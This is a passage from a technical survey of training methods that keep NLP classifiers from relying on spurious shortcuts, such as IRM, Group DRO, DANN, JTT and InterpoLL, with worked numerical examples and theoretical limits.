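The list $r$ contains a 1 for each word that people consider important and a 0 for the others. The list $\hat{r}$ contains the model's own importance scores, which may come from gradients, attention or a separately trained extractor. $\Phi$ measures the mismatch between the two lists. For "Spielberg's film is superb", a person would mark only the last word, so $r=(0,0,0,1)$. If the model's scores are $(0.8,0.1,0.1,0.5)$, their mean squared difference from $r$ is 0.23. Moving the scores to $(0.1,0.1,0.1,0.9)$ lowers it to 0.01. An alternative, order loss, requires only that every important word score higher than every unimportant one,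 which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in the human marks.

People can mark words in individual examples, or in only a sample of them to save labour, or they can supply one word list for the whole task. In toxicity detection, such a list could mark identity words as unimportant wherever they occur, which targets the known shortcut directly. The approach assumes that the importance scores reflect what the model uses, and that the shortcut consists of words a person can identify. A shortcut such as word overlap between two questions is harder to express this way. In "flights from Florida to New York", nearly every word matters, and marking them all as important does not teach the model to attend to their order.

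## Methods that use domains, groups or a guess at the shortcut

Most regularisers use only labelled text, which doesn't show what cues will fail on other data. Other methods add information that might identify those cues. Some use domain labels, which record each example's source, and others use group labels, which record whether an example contains a known shortcut. When neither is available, a helper model that relies heavily on the shortcut can indicate which examples can be labelled correctly using it.

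### A small example with two cues

Several of these methods are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work out by hand. The numbers come from an experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, who planted words in texts to act as shortcuts. Suppose two websites, A and B, supply equal numbers of reviews, half of them positive on each site. Every review contains a text cue, which represents the opinion the review expresses, and a planted token, either "sun" or "moon". The text cue indicates the correct label 80% of the time on both sites. "Sun" indicates a positive label and "moon" a negative one, and the token is correct 70% of the time on A and 90% on B. The text cue and the token are independent given the label.

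ERM pools the two sites. In the pooled data, the token is right 80% of the time, as often as the text cue, so the best predictor gives them equal weight. Let the model's score be the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive. Each cue adds $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.386$ to the score if it points to positive and subtracts 1.386 if it points to negative. Two positive cues give a score of 2.773, or a probability of 16/17. If the cues disagree, the score is 0 and the probability is one half. Both cues are right in 64% of the reviews, both are wrong in 4%, and they disagree in 32%, so the average log-loss is

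$$-0.64\ln\tfrac{16}{17}-0.04\ln\tfrac{1}{17}-0.32\ln\tfrac{1}{2}=0.374$$

The text cue alone gives a loss of 0.500, so ERM also uses the token. Suppose that on a third site the token always points to the wrong label. The text cue is still right in 80% of the reviews, but the token cancels it, and breaking the ties at random gets half of these reviews right. In the other 20%, both cues are wrong. Accuracy is therefore 40%, compared with 80% for the text cue alone. Pooled accuracy on A and B would not reveal this weakness, because both predictors score 80% there.

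### Matching features across domains

Domain-adversarial training removes information about the source from a model's features. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach two classifiers to one encoder. One predicts the label, and the other predicts which domain the example came from. With $\mathcal{L}_y$ for the label loss and $\mathcal{L}_d$ for the domain loss, the objective of the resulting network (DANN) is

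$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\mathcal{L}_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

Training minimises $E$ over the encoder's weights $\theta_f$ and the label classifier's weights $\theta_y$, and maximises it over the domain classifier's weights $\theta_d$. One step goes as follows:

1. A batch with reviews from both sites passes through the encoder, and the two classifiers make their predictions.
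2. The optimiser changes $\theta_y$ to lower the label loss and $\theta_d$ to lower the domain loss.
3. It changes the encoder by $\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate. The minus sign inside the brackets means that this update raises the domain loss.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier lets standard software compute all the gradients in one backward pass. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. If training succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance.

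CORAL (correlation alignment) has the same aim but needs no second classifier. It compares the covariance matrices of the features, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For $d$ features with covariance matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$ in the two domains, the penalty that Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add to the label loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_A-C_B\rVert_F^2$$

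The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. In each training step, the program computes both matrices from the current batch, adds the weighted penalty to the label loss and updates the network. The label loss is needed because a network that mapped every text to the same point would have a CORAL penalty of zero. Sun and Saenko choose the penalty's weight so that the label loss and the penalty are about equal at the end of training. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that covariances can miss more complicated differences between domains.

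Both methods were originally tools for domain adaptation, where developers already have unlabelled text from the target domain. Domain generalisation allows no such text, so *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) matches features between several labelled training domains instead. Its version of CORAL matches the means as well as the covariances. This approach relies on the assumption that features which don't distinguish the training domains will also behave the same way in a new one.

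Matching features is a poor defence against the planted token. With each cue coded as 1 or −1, the covariance between the text cue and the token is 0.24 on A and 0.48 on B, so a model that keeps both as features has a CORAL penalty of 0.0072. A model that keeps only the token has no penalty. "Sun" occurs in half of the reviews on each site, so a domain classifier that receives only the token can do no better than chance. The token alone also has the same pooled loss as the text cue alone, 0.500. DANN and CORAL therefore do not favour the text cue over the token. They are better suited to a word like "Pyrex", which is common in kitchen reviews and rare elsewhere, though they would also discourage the use of "delicious".

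Differences in label proportions cause a worse failure. If half of the reviews on one site are positive and 90% on the other, a good sentiment feature differs between the sites, and both methods penalise it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that identical feature distributions force a classifier to predict each label equally often in both domains. A classifier that is perfect on the balanced site would call half of the other site's reviews positive, and so could get at most 60% of them right. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, but the proportions they state allow 60%.)

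A variant of DANN matches the features separately within each label. This would penalise features that encode the planted token, since "sun" occurs in 70% of positive reviews on A and 90% on B. But it would also penalise legitimate differences in how people express the same opinion, such as those between praise for a saucepan and praise for a novel.

If the domain labels are random, matching features has almost no effect. The two sets of features already have the same distribution, apart from sampling noise, so training is close to ERM.

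### Equalising the loss across domains

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, compares losses instead of features. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives its objective for $m$ environments with average losses $R_1$ to $R_m$:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\text{Var}\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}$$

A model that relies on an unstable cue does better where the cue is more reliable, so its losses differ between environments. In the example, the predictor that uses both cues has a loss of 0.467 on A and 0.281 on B, with a variance of 0.0087. The predictor that uses only the text cue has a loss of 0.500 on both, so its variance is zero. Of these two predictors, the one that uses only the text cue has the lower objective if $\beta$ is above about 29.

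A training step computes the average loss on a batch from each site, then the variance of these losses. With two sites, the gradient of the objective weights each site's loss $R_e$ by $1+\beta(R_e-\bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the two losses. At $\beta=5$, the two-cue predictor's loss on A has a weight of 1.47 and its loss on B a weight of 0.53. Above $\beta=10.7$, the weight on B becomes negative, so the update raises the loss on B. This discourages use of the token, because B has the lower loss only because the token predicts the label better there.

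V-REx fails when one environment is harder for a reason unrelated to the shortcut. If A has more mislabelled reviews than B, even a model that ignores the token will have a higher loss on A. V-REx can then make the model worse on B without improving it on A. The V-REx paper also reports this weakness, and finds that IRM works better when the amount of noise varies. If the environments are random halves of one dataset, their losses are nearly equal for any predictor, so the penalty has almost no effect and the model keeps relying on the token.

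### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM looks for features on which one classifier is the best choice in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a constrained problem, with $\Phi$ for the part of the model that computes features and $w$ for the classifier on top:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\underset{\bar{w}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;R^e(\bar{w}\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

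If the features include the planted token, the best classifier for site A gives the token less weight than the best classifier for site B does, so no single classifier satisfies the constraint. If the features contain only the text cue, the same classifier is best on both sites.

Checking the constraint directly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment each time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1. Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and outputs the score itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1:

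$$\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{dR^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in one environment. If it would, the model's predictions there are underconfident or overconfident, and the penalty is positive.

#### The penalty in numbers

For a single review, let $m$ be the score in favour of the correct label, which is negative if the model favours the wrong one. The log-loss with the multiplier is $\ln(1+e^{-wm})$, and its derivative at $w=1$ is $-m/(1+e^{m})$. The predictor with both cues gives three cases:

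- If both cues are right, $m=2.773$ and the derivative is −0.163.
- If both are wrong, $m=-2.773$ and the derivative is 2.609.
- If they disagree, $m=0$ and the derivative is 0.

On A, both cues are right in $0.8\times0.7=56\%$ of the reviews and both are wrong in $0.2\times0.3=6\%$. The average derivative is $0.56\times(-0.163)+0.06\times2.609=0.065$. Because this is positive, smaller scores would lower the loss, which means the model is too confident on A, where the token is less reliable than in the pooled data. On B, the shares are 72% and 2% and the average derivative is −0.065, so the model is too cautious.

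| | Both cues | Text cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on A | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| Loss on B | 0.281 | 0.500 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0.748 | 1.001 |
| Derivative on A | 0.065 | 0 |
| Derivative on B | −0.065 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared derivatives | 0.0085 | 0 |
| Accuracy if the token is always wrong | 40% | 80% |

Using the text cue alone raises the loss by 0.253 and lowers the penalty by 0.0085, so it gives the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above $0.253/0.0085$, or about 30.

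This calculation compares only these two predictors, and IRMv1 might find neither. The text cue alone is never exactly optimal at a finite $\lambda$, because giving the token a tiny weight $b$ lowers the loss roughly in proportion to $b$ but raises the penalty only in proportion to $b^2$. A large $\lambda$ can make the token's weight very small, but not zero.

#### A training step and the choice of λ

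One IRMv1 step, following the code that Arjovsky and colleagues provide, works like this:

1. The program draws a batch from each environment, computes the scores and multiplies them by the dummy $w=1$.
2. It splits each batch into halves, computes the average derivative with respect to $w$ on each half, and multiplies the two results.
3. It adds up the losses and the weighted penalties, and backpropagates the total through the model.
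4. The optimiser updates the model's weights. The dummy stays at 1.

The split in the second step avoids a bias. The square of a single noisy estimate is too large on average, because the squared noise has a positive mean. Estimates from two separate halves have independent noise, so their product is correct on average.

Published values of $\lambda$ vary widely. Grunenwald and colleagues tried values from 50 to 125 and settled on 100. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) selects $\lambda$ from values between 10,000 and 100,000. Like the original IRM experiments, it applies the large penalty only after 190 steps, so that the model first learns some useful features. Ordinary validation data are a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$, because in the example the predictor that uses the token has the lower loss on both sites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation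 method is incomplete without a rule for choosing such settings.

#### When the environments are wrong

IRM depends on environments in which the shortcut's reliability varies and the task does not. In a random split of one dataset, the token is right 80% of the time in both halves, so ERM's predictor is optimal in each half, its penalty is zero, and IRM gives the same result as ERM. The same happens if A and B are real sites where the token is equally reliable. Splitting the data by an arbitrary property does produce differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM needs.

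Differences between environments can also make a real cue appear unstable. If one site reviews restaurants and the other films, the relation between "delicious" and a positive label changes, and IRM penalises the word. Grunenwald and colleagues explain that a change in label proportions has a similar effect in tasks such as sentiment classification, where the writer's opinion produces the text. Suppose a review with a positive text cue has an 80% chance of a positive label when there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the chance rises to $0.72/0.74$, or 97%. IRM would penalise the cue for this difference, although people express their opinions in the same way in both cases.

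IRMv1 has weaknesses even with good environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can miss the stable relation in very simple problems, and *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the IRMv1 penalty cannot distinguish between solutions with zero training loss.

### Group labels

Group labels, unlike domain labels, identify the shortcut, so someone has to name it in advance and mark where it occurs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of class and shortcut. In MNLI, where negation words suggest "contradiction", they split each of the three classes by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, which makes six groups. The smallest, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

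Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the program keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and adjusts it gradually. At each step, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model to reduce the weighted sum $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

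In the review example, the label and the token define four groups. The predictor that uses both cues has a loss of 0.187 in the two groups where the token is right and 1.121 in the two where it is wrong. If all four group weights start at 0.25 and $\eta=0.1$, one step of group DRO raises the weight of each group with a wrong token to 0.262 and lowers the others to 0.238. After ten steps with the same losses, the weights would be 0.359 and 0.141. ERM, by comparison, in effect gives each group with a wrong token a weight of 0.10. A predictor that uses only the text cue has a loss of 0.500 in every group, and no other predictor has a lower worst-group loss, so group DRO's ideal solution ignores the token.

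The outcome is different if the groups are the two websites. Group DRO then minimises the loss on A, the worse site, where the token is still right 70% of the time. The resulting predictor gives the token a weight of 0.847 instead of 1.386. That happens to be enough to keep 80% accuracy on the third site, because the text cue's weight of 1.386 is now larger and the model follows the text cue whenever the two disagree. If the token had been right 85% of the time on A, its weight would have been 1.735, and the model would have followed it instead. Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. Any cue that helps in all of them can therefore survive.

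Similarly, group labels for one shortcut don't directly protect against another, so groups based on negation don't directly protect against reliance on word overlap. If majority examples are wrongly placed in a minority group, they lower its average loss and hide the model's poor performance on the real minority examples. If a group has a high loss because its texts are ambiguous or have the wrong task labels, Group DRO will keep giving it more weight even though the model can't improve on it.

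If a large model memorises every training example, all groups also have a loss near zero, which leaves Group DRO nothing to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine Group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping, which stop the model from memorising the minority examples and keep the loss on them high enough to guide training. They also propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. A group with 100 times fewer examples gets an adjustment ten times as large, because its training loss is a less reliable guide to its test loss.

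#### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses group labels only after ordinary training has finished. It assumes that ERM's encoder has learned features for both the shortcut and the task, and that the final classifier has merely weighted them badly. The developer freezes the encoder $h$, discards the classifier, and trains a new one, $V$, on a set $S$ with equal numbers of examples from each group:

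$$\min_V\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell\big(V h(x),y\big)+\lambda\lVert V\rVert_1$$

The penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours a classifier that uses few features. Each training step computes the frozen features for a batch from $S$ and updates only $V$. In a balanced set of reviews, the token is right half the time, so it doesn't help the new classifier, while the text cue is still right 80% of the time.

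DFR needs few labelled examples and little computation, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The smallest of the six MNLI groups has 1,521 examples, so a balanced set could contain at most 9,126. Developers usually draw the set from data the encoder has not trained on, because an encoder that has memorised its minority examples may give them unusually clear features.

Retraining the last layer cannot add a feature that the encoder has not learned. For example, a paraphrase model whose encoder does not represent word order will still ignore word order after retraining, however well the groups are balanced. Balancing on the wrong attribute also leaves the real shortcut as predictive as before.

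### A helper model in place of labels

The remaining methods replace group labels with a helper model that is meant to rely on the shortcut. If developers know the shortcut, they can restrict the helper's input to it, for example by training on the hypothesis alone or on a count of shared words. The claim-only model that Schuster and colleagues trained on FEVER could be used as such a helper. If the shortcut is unknown, developers can use a small model or stop training early, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. They then treat the examples this helper gets right as likely majority examples and the rest as likely minority examples.

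#### Product of experts

A product of experts trains the main model together with the helper, so that the main model has little to gain from cues that the helper already covers. Their combined prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{helper}}(y\mid x)$$

Training minimises $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the correct label, usually with the helper frozen. At test time, developers use only the main model.

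Suppose two question pairs each share nearly all their words, but the first is labelled "same" and the second "different". A helper that uses word overlap might give "same" a probability of 0.9 for both. At the start of training, the main model gives each label 0.5, so the combined probability of the correct label is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. The size of the update to the main model's score is 1 minus this probability, which is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. Under ERM, both updates would be 0.5.

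In the review example, ERM's best score is the sum of the contributions from the text cue and the token. An ideal helper supplies the token's contribution, so the main model's best score is the text cue's contribution alone. If the helper uses both cues, it already supplies the whole prediction, and the main model has nothing left to learn. If the helper gives every label the same probability, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, and training is the same as ERM.

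#### Confidence regularisation

Confidence regularisation, the method introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the targets instead of the updates. It uses an ordinary fine-tuned model as a teacher, and the main model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If $t_k$ is the teacher's probability for label $k$ and $b$ the helper's probability for the correct label, the new target and the loss are

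$$s_k=\frac{t_k^{\,1-b}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b}},\qquad \ell=-\sum_k s_k\log p_k$$

In each training step, the program looks up $t$ and $b$ for each example, computes the softened target and updates the main model towards it. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. If $b=0.9$, as for the high-overlap pair labelled "same", the target for that label falls to 0.57. If $b=0.1$, as for the pair labelled "different", it falls only to 0.93. The main model therefore learns to be less confident on examples where overlap could supply the answer than on examples where it could not.

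The softening never changes which label has the highest target, so a bad helper mostly makes the main model less confident. For example, the helper might give "positive" a very high probability because a review contains the word "excellent", and the main model would then learn to predict "positive" with unnecessarily low confidence. For the same reason, if the teacher gets a minority example wrong, the target still favours the wrong label. A helper with no information doesn't reduce the method to ERM. With two labels and $b=0.5$ for every example, a teacher probability of 0.95 becomes a target of 0.81.

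#### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses only the helper's mistakes. The first round trains an ordinary model, usually for a short time, and collects the set $M$ of training examples that it misclassifies. The second round trains a fresh model with these examples counted $u$ times:

$$\sum_{i\notin M}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+u\sum_{i\in M}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Each step in the second round is an ordinary ERM step, except that the batch contains more examples from $M$ or their losses get more weight.

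How well JTT works depends on what the first model has learned. In the review example, a first model that used only the token would misclassify exactly the 20% of reviews where the token is wrong. Counting these reviews four times would give them the same total weight as the other 80%, so the token would become uninformative, while the text cue would still be right 80% of the time. But a first model that used both cues equally, as ERM's best predictor does, would also misclassify many reviews where the text cue is wrong. With $u=4$, each cue would then be right in 65% of the weighted data, so JTT would have weakened the text cue as much as the shortcut.

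Like focal loss, JTT gives extra weight to mislabelled and ambiguous examples. If the first model trains for so long that it makes no mistakes, $M$ is empty and the second round repeats ERM.

Sources disagree about whether JTT needs group labels. Grunenwald and colleagues say that it does not, while Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, list it among the methods that need prior information about minority examples. They probably differ because training uses no group labels but tuning often does. Developers commonly choose $u$ and the length of the first round by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

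#### InterpoLL

Korakakis and colleagues argue that reweighting examples mainly changes the final classifier and leaves the features close to those ERM would learn. DFR takes advantage of this, but the unchanged features are a drawback if the aim is to remove the shortcut from them. Their method, InterpoLL, mixes features from minority examples into those of majority examples.

The helper is TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT. Korakakis and colleagues treat the training examples that it misclassifies as the minority and the rest as the majority. A training step for the main model then has four parts:

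1. The program draws an ordinary batch. For each majority example $x_i$, it picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label.
2. It draws a proportion $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 0.5.
3. It blends the encoder's output for the two examples, $z_i=(1-\lambda)f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$. Minority examples in the batch keep their own features.
4. The classifier predicts the label from these features, and the optimiser updates the whole model on the average of

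$$\ell\big(f_{\text{cls}}(z_i),y_i\big)$$

Unlike ordinary mixup, InterpoLL blends examples that share a label but probably differ in the shortcut. Suppose one feature is 1 for question pairs with high word overlap and 0 for the others. A typical majority pair labelled "same" has the value 1, and its minority partner, a paraphrase in different words, has the value 0. Blending them gives $1-\lambda$, or 0.75 on average. For majority pairs labelled "different", the average rises from 0 to 0.25, so the gap between the labels halves, from 1 to 0.5.

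The gap does not close completely. Because $\lambda$ stays below 0.5, a threshold at 0.5 would still classify the blended majority examples correctly, but it would misclassify the minority examples, which keep their original features. Limiting $\lambda$ also ensures that most of each blend comes from the example it replaces.

InterpoLL relies on TinyBERT's errors to choose which examples to blend. If TinyBERT misclassifies no examples with a given label, InterpoLL has no pairs to blend for that label and trains on it as ERM would. If a review has the wrong label, TinyBERT will probably misclassify it, and the review's features can then make up almost half of a blend with a correctly labelled one. If TinyBERT classifies positive reviews correctly because they contain "excellent", InterpoLL will blend them with positive reviews that TinyBERT misclassified, many of which lack the word. This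 weakens a cue that is relevant to the task.

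## What theory says about when these methods can work

In the review example, IRM can separate the planted token from the text cue because there is only one such token and its reliability differs between the two sites. Real text contains many shortcuts, and a large network can satisfy a penalty in many ways. Theorists have worked out how these complications affect IRM, penalties on a named shortcut, Group DRO and ordinary weight penalties. Most of the proofs concern models far simpler than BERT, so some of their steps may not hold for a fine-tuned language model.

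### IRM with too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data with two kinds of hidden feature. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. The stable features $z_c$ relate to it in the same way everywhere, while the unstable features $z_e$ relate to it differently in each environment $e$:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I)$$

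Each feature is a noisy number that averages $\mu$ on positive examples and $-\mu$ on negative ones. The model receives an invertible mixture of these features, with unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture and the model are both linear, IRM's optimum is the best stable predictor only when there are more environments than unstable features.

With fewer environments, the variation in different cues can cancel out. Suppose reviews contain two unstable cues with these average strengths (the $\mu$ in the formula) and a noise variance of 1:

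| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Training site B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New site | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Neither cue is stable, but their sum is equally strong on both training sites, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal for both. IRM therefore treats the sum as a stable feature. If the data also contain a stable cue with a strength of 1, that cue alone gives 84% accuracy on every site. Combining it with the sum gives 99% on A and B, so IRM uses the combination, as would a linear model trained with ERM. The combination is 7% accurate on the new site. A third training site where both unstable cues had a strength of 1 would have revealed the problem, because their sum would be 2 there.

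The general proof works the same way. A misleading combination must satisfy one equation per environment, and each unstable feature has one adjustable weight. If there are at least as many weights as equations, a solution normally exists.

In a review dataset, every brand, product and actor could be an unstable feature, so the sources are unlikely to outnumber these features. Treating each reviewer as an environment would provide more environments, but each would contain few reviews, and the theorem assumes unlimited data. The two-environment experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues are closer to the favourable case, since they plant one shortcut at a time and train only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. Success in these experiments is weak evidence that a method would work on a dataset with hundreds of shortcuts.

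A nonlinear model can also satisfy the penalty by treating familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor in three steps:

1. They draw a ball around the average unstable features of each class in each training environment.
2. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the stable features.
3. Outside them, it gives the same answers as ERM.

With many unstable features, almost all the training data fall inside the balls. For 100 unstable features and a suitable radius, the proof shows that at most about four training examples in a million fall outside. The penalty is computed on training data, so it is close to zero. But data from a sufficiently different new environment fall almost entirely outside the balls, where the predictor is no better than ERM. If the unstable features reverse strongly enough, more than 97% of its predictions can be wrong.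 The same construction works against V-REx.

This proves that a bad solution exists with nearly the same objective value as the good one, but not that training will find it. A fine-tuned language model is flexible enough to represent the bad solution, but it starts from pretrained weights and usually trains for only a few epochs, and the proof doesn't account for either condition. The experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues can't show whether full fine-tuning would find the bad solution, because they keep the encoder frozen and leave full fine-tuning to future work.

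### What IRMv1 misses

IRMv1 has an additional weakness, because it checks only whether scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with two cues. In terms of the reviews, suppose the text cue is right 90% of the time on both sites, and the token is right 80% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Predictions range from −1 to 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Let $a$ be the score for the text cue's label when the cues agree and $b$ the score when they disagree. If the token is wrong in a share $\beta$ of the reviews, IRMv1's condition becomes

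$$(0.9-0.8\beta)a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)b^2=(0.9-\beta)a+(\beta-0.1)b$$

Ignoring the token means $a=b$, and $a=b=0.8$ satisfies the equation. Two pairs with $a+b=1.25$ also satisfy it, and both use the token. Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so any pair that satisfies it on two sites satisfies it on every site, and adding more sites cannot rule that pair out.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, token right 80% | Loss, token right 75% | Loss, token right 10% |
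|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Here a larger penalty makes the model rely on the token more than ERM does. However, $b$ is positive in all three rows, so all three predictors follow the text cue and have 90% accuracy on every site. They differ only in confidence, which most experiments on text don't measure. In the paper's experiments with neural networks on an image version of the problem, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

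Sampling noise can also make IRMv1 fail. In another example from the paper, the stable cue is wrong 25% of the time and the shortcut is wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the environment. If these rates change by at most half a percentage point, as they might in a finite sample, the strict form of IRMv1 predicts zero for every input. A very large $\lambda$ can therefore stop the model from using the stable cue as well as the shortcut.

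*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse on two coloured-digit problems. With one optimiser, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, which is the log-loss from giving two classes equal probability. With another, its test losses were 0.69 and 0.47, compared with 0.64 and 0.29 for the paper's proposed penalty. Some of IRMv1's failures may therefore be specific to its penalty, although this evidence comes from images.

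### Whether the text causes the label

If developers can name the irrelevant attribute, they can penalise its influence directly. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this attribute $Z$. They want a predictor whose output would be the same if $Z$ were different, $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$. Nobody observes the same text written with a different $Z$, so they derive a condition that can be tested on ordinary data and that depends on how the label arose.

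Grunenwald and colleagues classify film descriptions as thriller or romance. A film's genre shapes its description, so the label causes the text. Suppose that the irrelevant attribute is length, and that 70% of thriller descriptions but only 30% of romance descriptions are long. With equal numbers of each genre, a perfect classifier that does not use length will predict "thriller" for 70% of the long descriptions and 30% of the short ones. Its predictions vary with length overall, but not within a genre. The right condition is therefore independence given the label, $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$. Requiring the classifier to predict "thriller" equally often for long and short descriptions would limit its accuracy to 80%.

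Helpfulness ratings work the other way round, because people read a review before voting on it, so the text causes the label. Let $Z$ be the review's sentiment, and suppose that book reviews tend to be more positive and also attract more helpful votes regardless of their content. Product type is then a confounder, a common cause of $Z$ and the label. A good predictor would rely on how informative the review is. If informativeness is unrelated to sentiment, the predictions should be independent of sentiment overall, $f(X)\perp Z$, but they will not be independent within a label. Among reviews with many helpful votes, more of the positive ones got their votes for being about books, so the positive ones are less informative on average. A penalty that enforces independence within each label would therefore discourage the good predictor.

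Selection can also link $Z$ to the label, for example if a dataset includes only films with many reviews. Independence given the label is then the right condition even when the text causes the label, provided that there is no confounding and that the parts of the text $Z$ affects add no further information about the label.

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty on the difference between the distributions of predictions for $Z=0$ and $Z=1$. The marginal penalty compares them over all examples, and the conditional penalty compares them within each label. They also prove that if new data has the same causal structure and label proportions as the training data, and only the confounder or the selection changes, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor on the new data. Where the text causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions,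 such as additive effects if there is a confounder. Unlike IRM, the method needs only one environment, but it needs labels for $Z$.

They tested this argument directly by fine-tuning BERT. In one task, the model predicts whether a reviewed product carries the tag "Clothing", and sentiment is the irrelevant attribute. The product affects the text, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. It made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, whereas the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did. In MNLI, the label also causes the text, because crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. With $Z$ marking negation words, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the marginal penalty did not.

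The causal direction can differ between datasets for the same task. A reviewer's star rating reflects the opinion that produced the text, but an annotator's sentiment label is caused by the text. In paraphrase identification, people usually judge questions that already exist, so the text causes the label. The theory fits word overlap less well, because overlap is real evidence that two questions mean the same thing. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their invariant predictor discards everything that $Z$ affects, even information that would help in every domain.

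The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and a large network can meet one of them by memorising the training data. If it predicts every training label with certainty, it makes the same prediction for all examples with the same label, so the conditional penalty is zero whatever cues it uses on new text.

Grunenwald and colleagues add that IRM's success depends on the source of the variation between environments. A stable relation remains for IRM to find if product type affects helpful votes equally on every site and only its link with sentiment varies, but not if books attract extra votes on one site and not on another. A change in the share of book reviews can also change the best predictor, even though every causal link stays the same, because sentiment becomes better or worse evidence that the product is a book.

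### Group DRO after the model has memorised its data

Memorisation is also the central problem for Group DRO, which has no high-loss group left to upweight once every group's training loss is near zero. The model is then optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. This argument applies to any architecture, provided the model is large enough to fit all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, with the six groups based on label and negation:

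| Training | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | ERM | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| 20 epochs | Group DRO | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| 3 epochs | ERM | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| 3 epochs | Group DRO | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

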